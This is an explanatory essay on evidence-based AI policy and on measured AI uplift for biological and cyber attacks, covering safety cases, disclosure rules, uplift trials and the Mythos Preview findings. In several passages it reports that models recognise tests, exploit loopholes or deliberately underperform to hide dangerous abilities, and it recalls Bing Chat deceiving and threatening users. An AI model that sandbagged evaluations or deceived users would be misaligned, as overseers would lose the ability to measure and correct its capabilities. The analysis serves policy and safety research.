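Suppose that 10 of 100 new models have a dangerous ability and that the tests catch six of them (these numbers are invented). The other 94 models pass, including four dangerous ones, so a model that passes still has about a 4% chance of being dangerous. If the models can recognise a test and hide what they can do, the tests might catch only one of the ten. A model that passes then has about a 9% chance of being dangerous, barely lower than the 10% chance before testing.

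Bengio and colleagues would therefore require the developer to make a safety case, a structured argument that identifies the hazards, describes the safeguards and shows that the risk will stay within limits set by the government. Others can check its claims. Makers of aircraft systems, medical devices and military software already write safety cases. The duty would be light for a weak model, since it is easy to show that a system with few capabilities can't do much harm.

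But for a very capable model, the duty might amount to a ban. Bengio and colleagues list risk assessment and the detection of dangerous capabilities as unsolved problems, so a developer could fail to prove that a safe model is safe. They want companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, which would help solve these problems. They cite estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

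### The evidence dilemma

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park to give them a shared account of the science. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, is organised around the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. The dilemma arises because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess.

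The writers do not recommend any policy or judge which mistake would be worse, so people on both sides of the argument could contribute. Bommasani and Kapoor were in the writing group with Stephen Casper, a critic of the evidence-first position, and Narayanan was a senior adviser.

Part of the delay comes from what Bengio, Clare and colleagues call the evaluation gap, meaning that a model's results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Benchmarks often make models look more useful than they are, because real work is messier than a test. But models also now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Developers also have reasons to keep important information to themselves.

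In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If they had followed a rule that required evidence of harm first, they would have released those models without the extra safeguards.

A government can ease the dilemma by making rules whose purpose is to produce evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments should start with such rules. David Krueger, of the Mila research institute in Montreal, had also co-written the *Science* article on extreme risks. Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell are computer scientists at MIT.

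### Why the evidence may mislead

Casper and colleagues accept the use of evidence but object to treating the existing evidence as a fair sample of the risks, and they give several reasons to think it isn't one.

Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft launched its Bing Chat assistant in February 2023, users found that it was sometimes deceptive and aggressive, and even threatened them, though it could not carry out the threats. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and managerial decisions that caused it. The public learned of the behavior only because users saw it, so a similar failure inside a company might never become known.

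Researchers also study what they can measure. It is fairly easy to train a language model not to make openly hostile statements about a group of people, and to check that the training worked. The same model may still associate the group with more negative words and ideas, which is harder to detect. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly tracked a model's general capability. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* complains that most safety studies take place in computer labs, far from the conditions in which people use AI.

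A record without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before breaking apart on its tenth, and Casper and colleagues write that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Yet a shuttle with a 10% chance of disaster on every flight would complete nine flights safely 39% of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). Nine successes are good evidence against a 50% chance of disaster but weak evidence against a 5% chance. For the same reason, a few years without an AI catastrophe cannot rule out a small yearly risk, especially if the models keep changing.

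AI researchers come from a narrow range of countries and backgrounds, and tend to be people who gain from new technology. Studies of fairness designed around race and gender in the West can miss caste, religion and language in India. An analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 found an overwhelming emphasis on performance and few references to users' rights or ethical principles. Technology companies also do much of the research themselves. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Another study found that most of the computer science professors it examined had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money.

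Not all of these biases make AI look safer than it is. As the California experts' report noted, companies have some reason to advertise how powerful their products are, and a researcher who finds an alarming behaviour gets more attention than one who finds nothing. Papers that praise a method's speed may still be right about its risks. But Casper and colleagues establish that the evidence is incomplete in ways that waiting will not fix. If Microsoft has no reason to publish its account of Bing Chat, for example, a legislature that waits five years will still not have that account.

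### Tobacco, climate and false alarms

Industries have exploited such gaps before, as the evidence-first scholars themselves acknowledged in 2025. Casper and colleagues call the method a "Deny and Delay Playbook" and find it in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run its campaign but later broke with the company. He wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

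To show how familiar the language is, Casper and colleagues print three warnings against hasty action with the subject removed and ask readers which is about AI. The three are hard to tell apart. One comes from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, and another from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against climate measures. The one about AI comes from a 2024 letter on SB 1047 by Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress.

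The puzzle shows that people can use reasonable words in a bad cause, but not that Lofgren's cause was bad. Someone who correctly doubted an exaggerated danger would have written much the same sentences. The danger turned out to be real in every historical case that Casper and colleagues list. A fair test of the playbook would also include cases where sceptics asked for evidence and the danger never appeared.

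The ozone layer is a closer parallel to AI than tobacco is. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the companies were denying it, whereas much of the evidence for the worst AI risks still consists of laboratory studies, models and theory. Scientists predicted the damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it. Their theory had little direct evidence behind it, but it was a good reason to start measuring, which is what Casper and colleagues want for AI.

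### Five missing affiliations

Casper and colleagues cited the 17 scholars' statement of September 2024 as an example of the industry's influence. They wrote that five of the scholars had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. The blog version of *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* names them as Fei-Fei Li, Joelle Pineau, Gaël Varoquaux, Ion Stoica and Percy Liang. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of World Labs, Together AI, Databricks, Anyscale and Probabl. A legislator who read the statement might have assumed they had no commercial stake in the result.

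A disclaimer added to the statement's website in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that all of them were expressing personal views. It did not name those authors or the companies. The *Science* article of July 2025 gave more detail, declaring outside positions for Li, Stoica and Liang. It listed none for Pineau or Varoquaux, who may have had nothing to declare by then.

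The charge of poor disclosure is therefore justified, and the count of five may be too low because it leaves out Dawn Song. She had declared in *Managing extreme AI risks* that she was president of Oasis Labs, a technology company, but the 2024 statement gave only her Berkeley post.

It is harder to say whether these ties influenced the argument. Bengio and colleagues also had many such ties. Jeff Clune advised Google DeepMind, Anca Dragan joined it after the paper was written, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. They disclosed these positions and still asked for much stricter rules on frontier companies. Casper and colleagues have a non-commercial interest too, since people who study AI audits would have more work if the law required audits. Readers need to know about such interests so that they can check the reasoning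 more carefully.

### An investor borrows the argument

Martin Casado, a partner at the technology venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned a US Senate forum in December 2023 that "doomsday predictions" made without evidence could lead to misguided regulation (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023). A year later, he put his case in more academic terms, arguing in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should not go beyond existing law until they understood the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems. He cited "a highly respected collection of organized experts".

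Casado kept the experts' term but changed its meaning. Kapoor and colleagues define a model's marginal risk as whatever it adds to the existing risk. Casado defines it as "a new class of risk" that requires a fundamental shift in policy, which is a much harder standard for any evidence to meet. If a model tripled the amount of online fraud, it would add a great deal of marginal risk under the first definition but perhaps none under the second, because fraud is an old crime.

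He was also selective about what the experts had recommended. Bommasani and colleagues had asked for an early-warning system as soon as possible, more transparency, and reports of misuse. Casado wrote that AI "appears to be tremendously safe" and that the best policy might be to invest in it aggressively. He had some evidence for this. Many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but in his view, far stronger models had since been used for years with little effect on security threats. Predictions that deepfakes would swing the 2024 US election had not come true. The history of the playbook leaves out false alarms like these, which are a fair reason to distrust confident predictions but do not show that stronger models will be equally harmless.

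Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors are not to blame for how an investor uses their terms, and misquoting a sound method for comparing risks does not make it unsound. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* warns against treating everyone who asks for evidence as one camp. But other people will use a standard for legislation, and its authors can predict who some of those people will be. *Marginal risk is BS* makes this distinction in a reply to a comment, saying that its target is the adoption of marginal risk as an official concept, not anyone's motives for using it.

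So misuse does count against a standard when its wording makes misuse easy. The 17 scholars never said what would meet their "high evidentiary standard", so an opponent of any law can always say that the evidence falls short. Casper and colleagues make a similar complaint about the four milestones in the 2024 statement. The first was a list of AI risks, but the statement didn't explain why the AI Risk Repository, a large public database that already existed, didn't qualify. Supporters of the standard "the developer must prove it is safe" need to be just as specific, because a company could misuse that standard just as easily to keep competitors out.

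### Why ignorance can justify a rule

The main argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* depends on the difference between substantive and process regulation. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. They think the opposite is true of process rules, because a lack of information is a reason to require people to provide it.

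They argue this without numbers, but a simple calculation makes the logic clearer. Suppose a ban would cost $10 billion and, if the harm is real, prevent all $100 billion of it. A government can decide now or first require a test that always gives the right answer.

| Chance that the harm is real (invented numbers) | Best choice without a test | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a test | Value of the test |
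|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No ban | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 5% | No ban | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 10% | Either | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |
| 50% | Ban | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| 100% | Ban | $10 billion | $10 billion | $0 |

In the second row, the government's best choice without a test is to allow the product and accept a 5% chance of losing $100 billion. With the test, it imposes the $10 billion ban only in the 5% of cases where the harm is real, for an expected cost of $0.5 billion. The test is worth most when the government can barely decide whether to ban the product, and it is worth nothing if the government is already certain whether the harm is real. If a legislator says that the evidence is too uncertain for a ban, that uncertainty is a good reason to require the test.

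An imperfect test is worth less. One that finds only half of the real dangers and raises no false alarms is worth $2.25 billion in the second row, half as much as the perfect test. Any test is worth nothing if the answer comes too late or if the government would ignore it. So the argument only supports rules that produce information somebody will act on.

Bengio and colleagues go further and would require a developer to make a convincing safety case before proceeding. That is a substantive rule, because it stops any developer that can't make the case. Casper and colleagues leave open whether governments should impose such rules before the evidence arrives.

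### Fifteen objectives and seven jurisdictions

Casper and colleagues turn the argument into 15 objectives for governments. One is to set up a public institute that studies AI risks and evaluates systems. Nine are about documentation. Developers would register their frontier systems, including those they use only internally, and describe each system's size, intended uses and expected behaviour. They would report on internal and independent risk assessments and on their plans for reducing the risks. They would also document how they monitor systems after release, protect them from theft and shut them down, and how much computing power they use and where.

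Two more objectives are meant to keep companies honest in these documents. Under the first, the public would see redacted versions and officials would see the full ones. Under the second, courts could compare a company's practices with those of its competitors. The last three objectives are to label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and have serious incidents reported promptly.

Casper and colleagues then checked how far seven jurisdictions had got by February 2025. Adding up the entries in their comparison gives these totals:

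| Jurisdiction | Adopted | Partly adopted, or only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Canada | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

Only the EU required reports on monitoring after release. No jurisdiction fully required independent risk assessments, and none had told its courts to compare companies' documents. The rows for Brazil and Canada overstated those countries' requirements even at the time, because Brazil's bill had passed only the Senate and Canada's had lapsed in January when the parliamentary session ended. The American row excludes state laws, so California's later SB 53 would not change it, even though that law meets several of the objectives.

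The totals measure laws on paper rather than how much a government finds out. Britain comes last, but its one entry is the AI Security Institute, which Casper and colleagues describe as building the capacity to evaluate risks. A country could meet several documentation objectives and still learn less than a good team of testers would.

### What the rules would cost

Casper and colleagues do call one cost "practically negligible", but they mean only the extra registration forms that some companies would have to fill in if a compute threshold covered them by accident. That seems right for a company that can afford to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. However, they support the claim by comparing the cost of the forms with the whole list of risks that AI poses to society, when they should compare it with the part of those risks that registration would remove.

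For the full set of 15, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* makes the more modest claim that process rules are generally much lighter than substantive ones. It adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do the most demanding things on the list, such as risk assessments. This argument works for those three companies but is less reassuring for a smaller developer without a compliance department. Even for a large company, a legal duty is a heavier burden than a promise it can reinterpret or drop. Independent assessors may also need deep access to a model, so the company would have to trust more people with its secrets. The paper does not estimate how much money or staff any of this would require.

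Casper and colleagues' argument about documentation also conflicts with the idea that it is cheap. They explain that lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers because an opposing lawyer may later show the memo to a jury. If the law required companies to keep such records, they would have to deal with the dangers or risk losing in court. Casper and colleagues expect this to be a powerful incentive, but it can only be powerful if the records expose companies to serious costs beyond the hours spent writing them.

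Companies also seem to consider independent audits more than a trivial expense. California's legislators dropped the audits from SB 53 while narrowing the bill to satisfy opponents, who would have had little reason to object if the expense were trivial.

Casper and colleagues' argument holds if the costs are lower than the value of the information, even if they are not negligible. In the invented example, a government that saw a 5% chance of harm could impose testing costs of up to $4.5 billion and still come out ahead. Real numbers might be less favourable, but a cost in the millions would not be enough on its own to reject the rules.

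Opponents may worry less about the first set of rules than about the bans and lawsuits that reports to the government could later support. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information had persuaded policymakers to go further. They think it would be hard to argue that a democracy needs protection from facts about the products it uses. That is convincing as long as the facts are representative. But companies would write most of the reports, and would find it easiest to report what is easiest to measure, so the official record would repeat some of the old biases. Outside testers can correct for part of this, but nobody can supply records of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

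### The measures both sides want

The two sides are much closer on these measures than their disagreement over SB 1047 suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors had already asked for incident reports, testing before release and, in 2024, possibly a register of capable models. Bengio and colleagues want compulsory incident reports, registration and protection for whistleblowers. They would also give outside auditors access to a model's internals from the start of its development. Casper and colleagues thank both Bommasani and Song for discussions that informed their paper.

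The evidence-first scholars ask for stronger protection for independent researchers than their critics, Casper and colleagues, do. Casper and colleagues would have companies state whether they protect outsiders who test their models in good faith. The *Science* article calls for legal protection for those researchers, which 350 researchers and advocates had requested in an open letter in May 2024.

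The two groups differ most over when to act and whether to make disclosure mandatory. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2024 that transparency requirements needed further study, including of how much work disclosure would create for developers. Casper and colleagues would impose the requirements now. A first law with a fixed review date would give both sides most of what they want, since the quickest way to learn how much work disclosure creates is to require it of a few large companies and record the hours they spend on it.

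## Whether AI adds to biological and cyber risk

Disclosure rules can only make public what somebody has measured, and many catastrophic risks have barely been measured. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are partial exceptions. Researchers can measure uplift in controlled trials and test models on simulated computer networks, and security firms can count the software flaws that criminals exploit. By December 2026, this work had answered some of the questions from 2023, although several of the answers concern models that companies have since replaced.

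### Two early studies of biological attacks

In January 2024 RAND and OpenAI each published an experiment on whether chatbots help people prepare a biological attack.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) report a RAND experiment with two chatbots from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot. Eight experts in biology or security scored the written plans on a 9-point scale, and a plan needed both sound biology and sound logistics to score well. Plans made with a chatbot averaged 3.30, and those made without one averaged 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 64% of the time.

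RAND could detect only a large effect because the comparison included just four internet-only teams. The published figures imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the data are consistent with a chatbot raising the average score by 0.8 points. The true effect would have had to be about 1.4 points for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. RAND added a team skilled at getting round a chatbot's safeguards, and it produced the best plan, though under less strict scoring. Mouton and colleagues attribute its success to careful reading of the scientific literature. Much of the worry about uplift concerns people who know little about biology or AI. Two further teams of such people had a chatbot and finished last and third from last, but no similar team worked without one, so the result does not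 show whether the chatbot helped them.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger experiment, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the biologists in that half got a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone answered five written research tasks, which experts marked out of 10 without knowing who had used the model. Accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students.

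Neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI had compared the groups on many tasks and measures, and because more comparisons make a chance result more likely, researchers usually require stronger evidence for each one. In a footnote, OpenAI added that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. The company also warned that a study of 100 people could detect only very large effects. Standard significance tests mainly guard against false alarms, and OpenAI cautioned that in this field missing a real danger may do far more harm.

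*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* cites both experiments as finding that language models do not "significantly" increase access to the information needed for an attack. In statistics, that means the researchers could not tell the effect from chance, but a legislator could easily take it to mean that the effect is small. RAND's announcement went further, saying that language models "do not increase the risk" of such an attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that both teams' conclusions might overstate their results.

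The same footnote in the marginal-risk paper contains a better argument, that information may not be the main obstacle. OpenAI found that a quick search already turned up detailed instructions, yet biological attacks are rare. Mouton and colleagues cite a database in which only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years used a biological weapon, and the median number of deaths was zero. Something other than a lack of information must be holding attackers back. A chatbot adds little if they mainly lack intent or materials. If they lack laboratory skill, the added risk depends on whether a chatbot can teach it, which neither 2024 experiment tested.

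### Safeguards before proof

Trials with people take months, so developers also relied on tests of the models alone. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones. Experts who could consult anything except AI and their colleagues scored about 22%. By July 2026 leading models scored about 52%, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026).

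A high score shows that a model can answer hard questions, but a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. Some developers therefore ran their own small trials. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic did so for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. That finding contributed to Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3.

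Trials of this kind had only about 8 to 10 participants, so their small size made them weaker evidence than the 2024 RAND and OpenAI experiments. They were enough for Anthropic because it asked whether it could rule out serious help from chatbots, and a small trial with a worrying result cannot do that. The 2024 experiments were designed to find proof that chatbots help. Anthropic could also reverse its decision later, which is harder for a legislature.

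The question has not become easier to answer since. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calls the evidence on biological uplift ambiguous and uneven across stages of the work. Among the 2026 models it surveys, one developer described its model's uplift as "modest", and another found it "less clear" that its model was below the next danger threshold. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which adds to the doubt because a model that notices an uplift trial might deliberately underperform.

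### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

In February 2026 two research groups published much longer trials. Both tested leading models from mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, but their results differed greatly.

Zhang and colleagues gave eight sets of biological problems to 57 novices, people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Ten, from fields such as philosophy and English, alternated between working with AI and without it. The researchers randomly assigned the other 47, who had scientific and programming backgrounds, to work either with AI or without it. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. On the virology test, they scored 28%, while novices with only the internet scored 5% and experts scored 22%.

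AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change if read as a multiple of accuracy. The gain is still large, and it probably understates what was possible, since the models alone often scored higher than novices using them. Safeguards made little difference, as almost 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of trouble getting past them.

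On the only set where AI brought no gain, people with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the central scientific paper on the problem, and they suspect that this removed AI's advantage, although mistakes in the instructions and refusals by some models also affected the scores. If they are right, much of AI's value to a novice comes from finding and selecting sources, and AI is less useful to anyone who already has the right ones.

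The laboratory trial came from Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models with their safety filters off. Participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the production of a virus, and the virus they used was harmless. The assessors did not know which group had produced the results.

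Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. AI users did better at growing cells, at 69% against 55%, but even this difference could have been due to chance. They also got further before they stopped, and at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, more AI users than non-users got through. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less confident in their assistants, while people in the other group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them.

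| Experiment | Participants | Time allowed | What graders assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack plans (2024) | 12 main teams of three researchers | Seven weeks, up to 80 hours each | Whether the plan looked workable | 0.2 points lower out of 9 with AI; could be chance |
| Written tasks (2024) | 50 biologists, 50 students | Five hours | Accuracy of the answers | 0.9 points higher out of 10 for biologists and 0.3 for students; could be chance |
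| Computer problems (2026) | 57 novices | Up to 13 hours for the longest | Correct answers or working code | Accuracy up from about 5% to 17% |
| Laboratory work (2026) | 153 novices | 39 sessions of four hours | Physical samples | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |

### Why the trials disagree

Part of the disagreement is statistical. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people in either group did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When they pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold gain from 2025 models, but it could easily have missed a twofold gain.

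The two trials also measured different things. Someone who answers a question correctly on a screen may still contaminate a sample or fail to notice that cells are dying. Biologists call the practical skill that prevents such mistakes tacit knowledge, and many people took the laboratory result as proof that the need for it protects society from novices with chatbots.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested that explanation with colleagues from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began with choices that people could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with choosing correctly, but only 29 went on to use a combination that could have worked. Twelve completed the task, so the success rate in the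 hands-on part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). Bad advice from the models was part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Better answers from a new model also do not prove that a person using it would succeed. But the reanalysis weakens the reassuring interpretation of the trial, because software updates can correct bad advice much faster than they can improve a user's manual skill.

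Some scientists at SecureBio, whose staff co-wrote the study of computer problems, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. On the other side, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the laboratory trial's two funders, though the funders did not control the design. Active Site registered the trial's main outcome in advance and did not tell the assessors which group each participant was in, so the trial's result depends least on anyone's prior opinion.

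AI could add to biological risk even if most people fail at the laboratory work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises a novice's chance of arriving at a correct plan from 20% to 60%, and that a tenth of people with a correct plan succeed in the laboratory. The overall success rate then triples, from 2% to 6%. In a trial with 76 people in each group, about one or two would succeed without AI and four or five with it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

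Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. In OpenAI's 2024 study, biologists did gain more than students, although they also had a less restricted model. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have contributed to a biological weapon. These cases show that people with relevant skills bring dangerous questions to chatbots, but not how much the chatbot helped, since nobody knows what the scientists would have managed without it.

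### What would settle the biological question

The most useful experiment would repeat the laboratory trial with current models, more people and some participants with basic training. If 6.6% of the internet group succeeded again, researchers would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. They could recruit fewer if they gave people more time or easier tasks, so that more of them finished. They would use harmless organisms, as Active Site did.

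Governments and developers should also decide before a trial how they will act on its result. OpenAI said in 2024 that nobody knew how much uplift was dangerous, and no trial can settle that. Governments and developers could agree, for example, that a plausible range entirely below a 1.5-fold gain would count against special restrictions, and that one entirely above a twofold gain would count in favour. The exact numbers matter less than choosing them before anyone knows the result.

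Any estimate of how much AI adds to these risks would soon go out of date. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but Active Site didn't publish its results on that model until nine months later. Those results still left open whether the model gave novices no benefit or more than doubled their performance.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial of the marginal risk of releasing Beam, a new model from the AI company Reflection. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledged that the sample was small, that one unusual result distorted it and that the difference between the models was not significant, but still concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because both models could help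 novices a great deal and to the same extent. To measure uplift, Reflection would have needed a group with only the internet.

### The 2024 judgement on software flaws

For cyberattacks, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* rated the marginal risk from automated vulnerability detection as low. This rating depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on more capable models not upsetting the balance between attack and defence.

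The paper acknowledged that attackers start with an advantage because they need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. But defenders can see inside their own systems and use AI to watch for attacks at machine speed. The paper's conclusion covered only the use of open models to find flaws. An attacker must also write an exploit, which uses the flaw to make a program do something its owner does not allow.

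### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic did not make the model generally available. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, gave a few major technology companies access so that they could fix their software first.

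Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. The institute also had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. The simulated network had no staff defending it, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the test doesn't show whether it could break into a well-defended company.

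*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, separates the two skills that an attacker needs. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. On the combined score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and its rival GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen no difference between the two models, partly because they looked at results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview or at tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

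Epoch AI was much less sure whether the model was better at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The security startup AISLE said even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. In curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was better than the AI tools the project had already used.

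Marginal-risk researchers had asked for this kind of comparison. Mythos Preview added a good deal to the ability to exploit known flaws. It added less, or less clearly, to the ability to find them, though it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

### More flaws, and the same share exploited

The security firm VulnCheck's count of software flaws publicly recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) also gives a slightly lower count from another tracker, which recorded 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. Only 442 of the flaws, about 0.5%, came from Anthropic, so its Project Glasswing cannot explain the doubling. This fits Epoch AI's view that many models can find flaws if someone pays for the search.

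AI may not explain all of the rise in published flaws. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, more organisations can now issue the official identifiers for flaws, which by itself raises the count. For that reason, the scoreboard does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published.

VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, much the same share as before. But the number of recorded flaws doubled, so if that share was the same in both years, the number exploited also doubled, from roughly 700 to 1,400. Greig (2026) reports in The Record that Google's researchers, who use a much narrower count, also found an increase. They counted 141 flaws both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two thirds higher than the 2025 total.

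All such counts miss some attacks. In November VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, free software that many medical practices use for patient records. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers began exploiting five newly published flaws within 24 hours. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, none of which was in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. Baines does not attribute the attacks to AI, but they show how little time a small clinic has to install a fix.

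Repairs are also slow. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, about 4% of the total, and listed another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. The backlog means that finding flaws is no longer the slow part of defence, although an unfixed flaw known only to its finder and the maintainer does no harm until an attacker finds it too.

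The most dangerous time may come just after a patch is published. In July a VulnCheck researcher said that AI had helped people who study flaws more than people who exploit them, and Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported figures consistent with this. But by September Google's researchers had seen attackers getting better at using AI to examine a patch, work out what it fixes and attack everyone who has not yet installed it. When defenders find and publish more flaws, they therefore also give attackers more to work with. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises security teams to look beyond severity scores and decide what to patch by whether attackers are using a flaw, which systems are exposed and how much damage a break-in would do.

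### Whether the test gave any warning

The 2024 conclusion was reasonable for the models of that year, and readers can now check each of its stated assumptions.

Defenders did have the best tools first in April 2026, but only because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. Ordinary competition would not have guaranteed them that lead, and such leads don't last. If leading open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, as the AI Security Institute estimated in July, open models would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November. Large technology companies have invested heavily in the new tools, as the verdict assumed they would, but the unrepaired flaws show that funding the search for flaws does not ensure they get fixed. The assumption of a stable balance between attack and defence looks the weakest, because models abruptly got better at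 writing exploits, the part of the work that had needed a skilled attacker.

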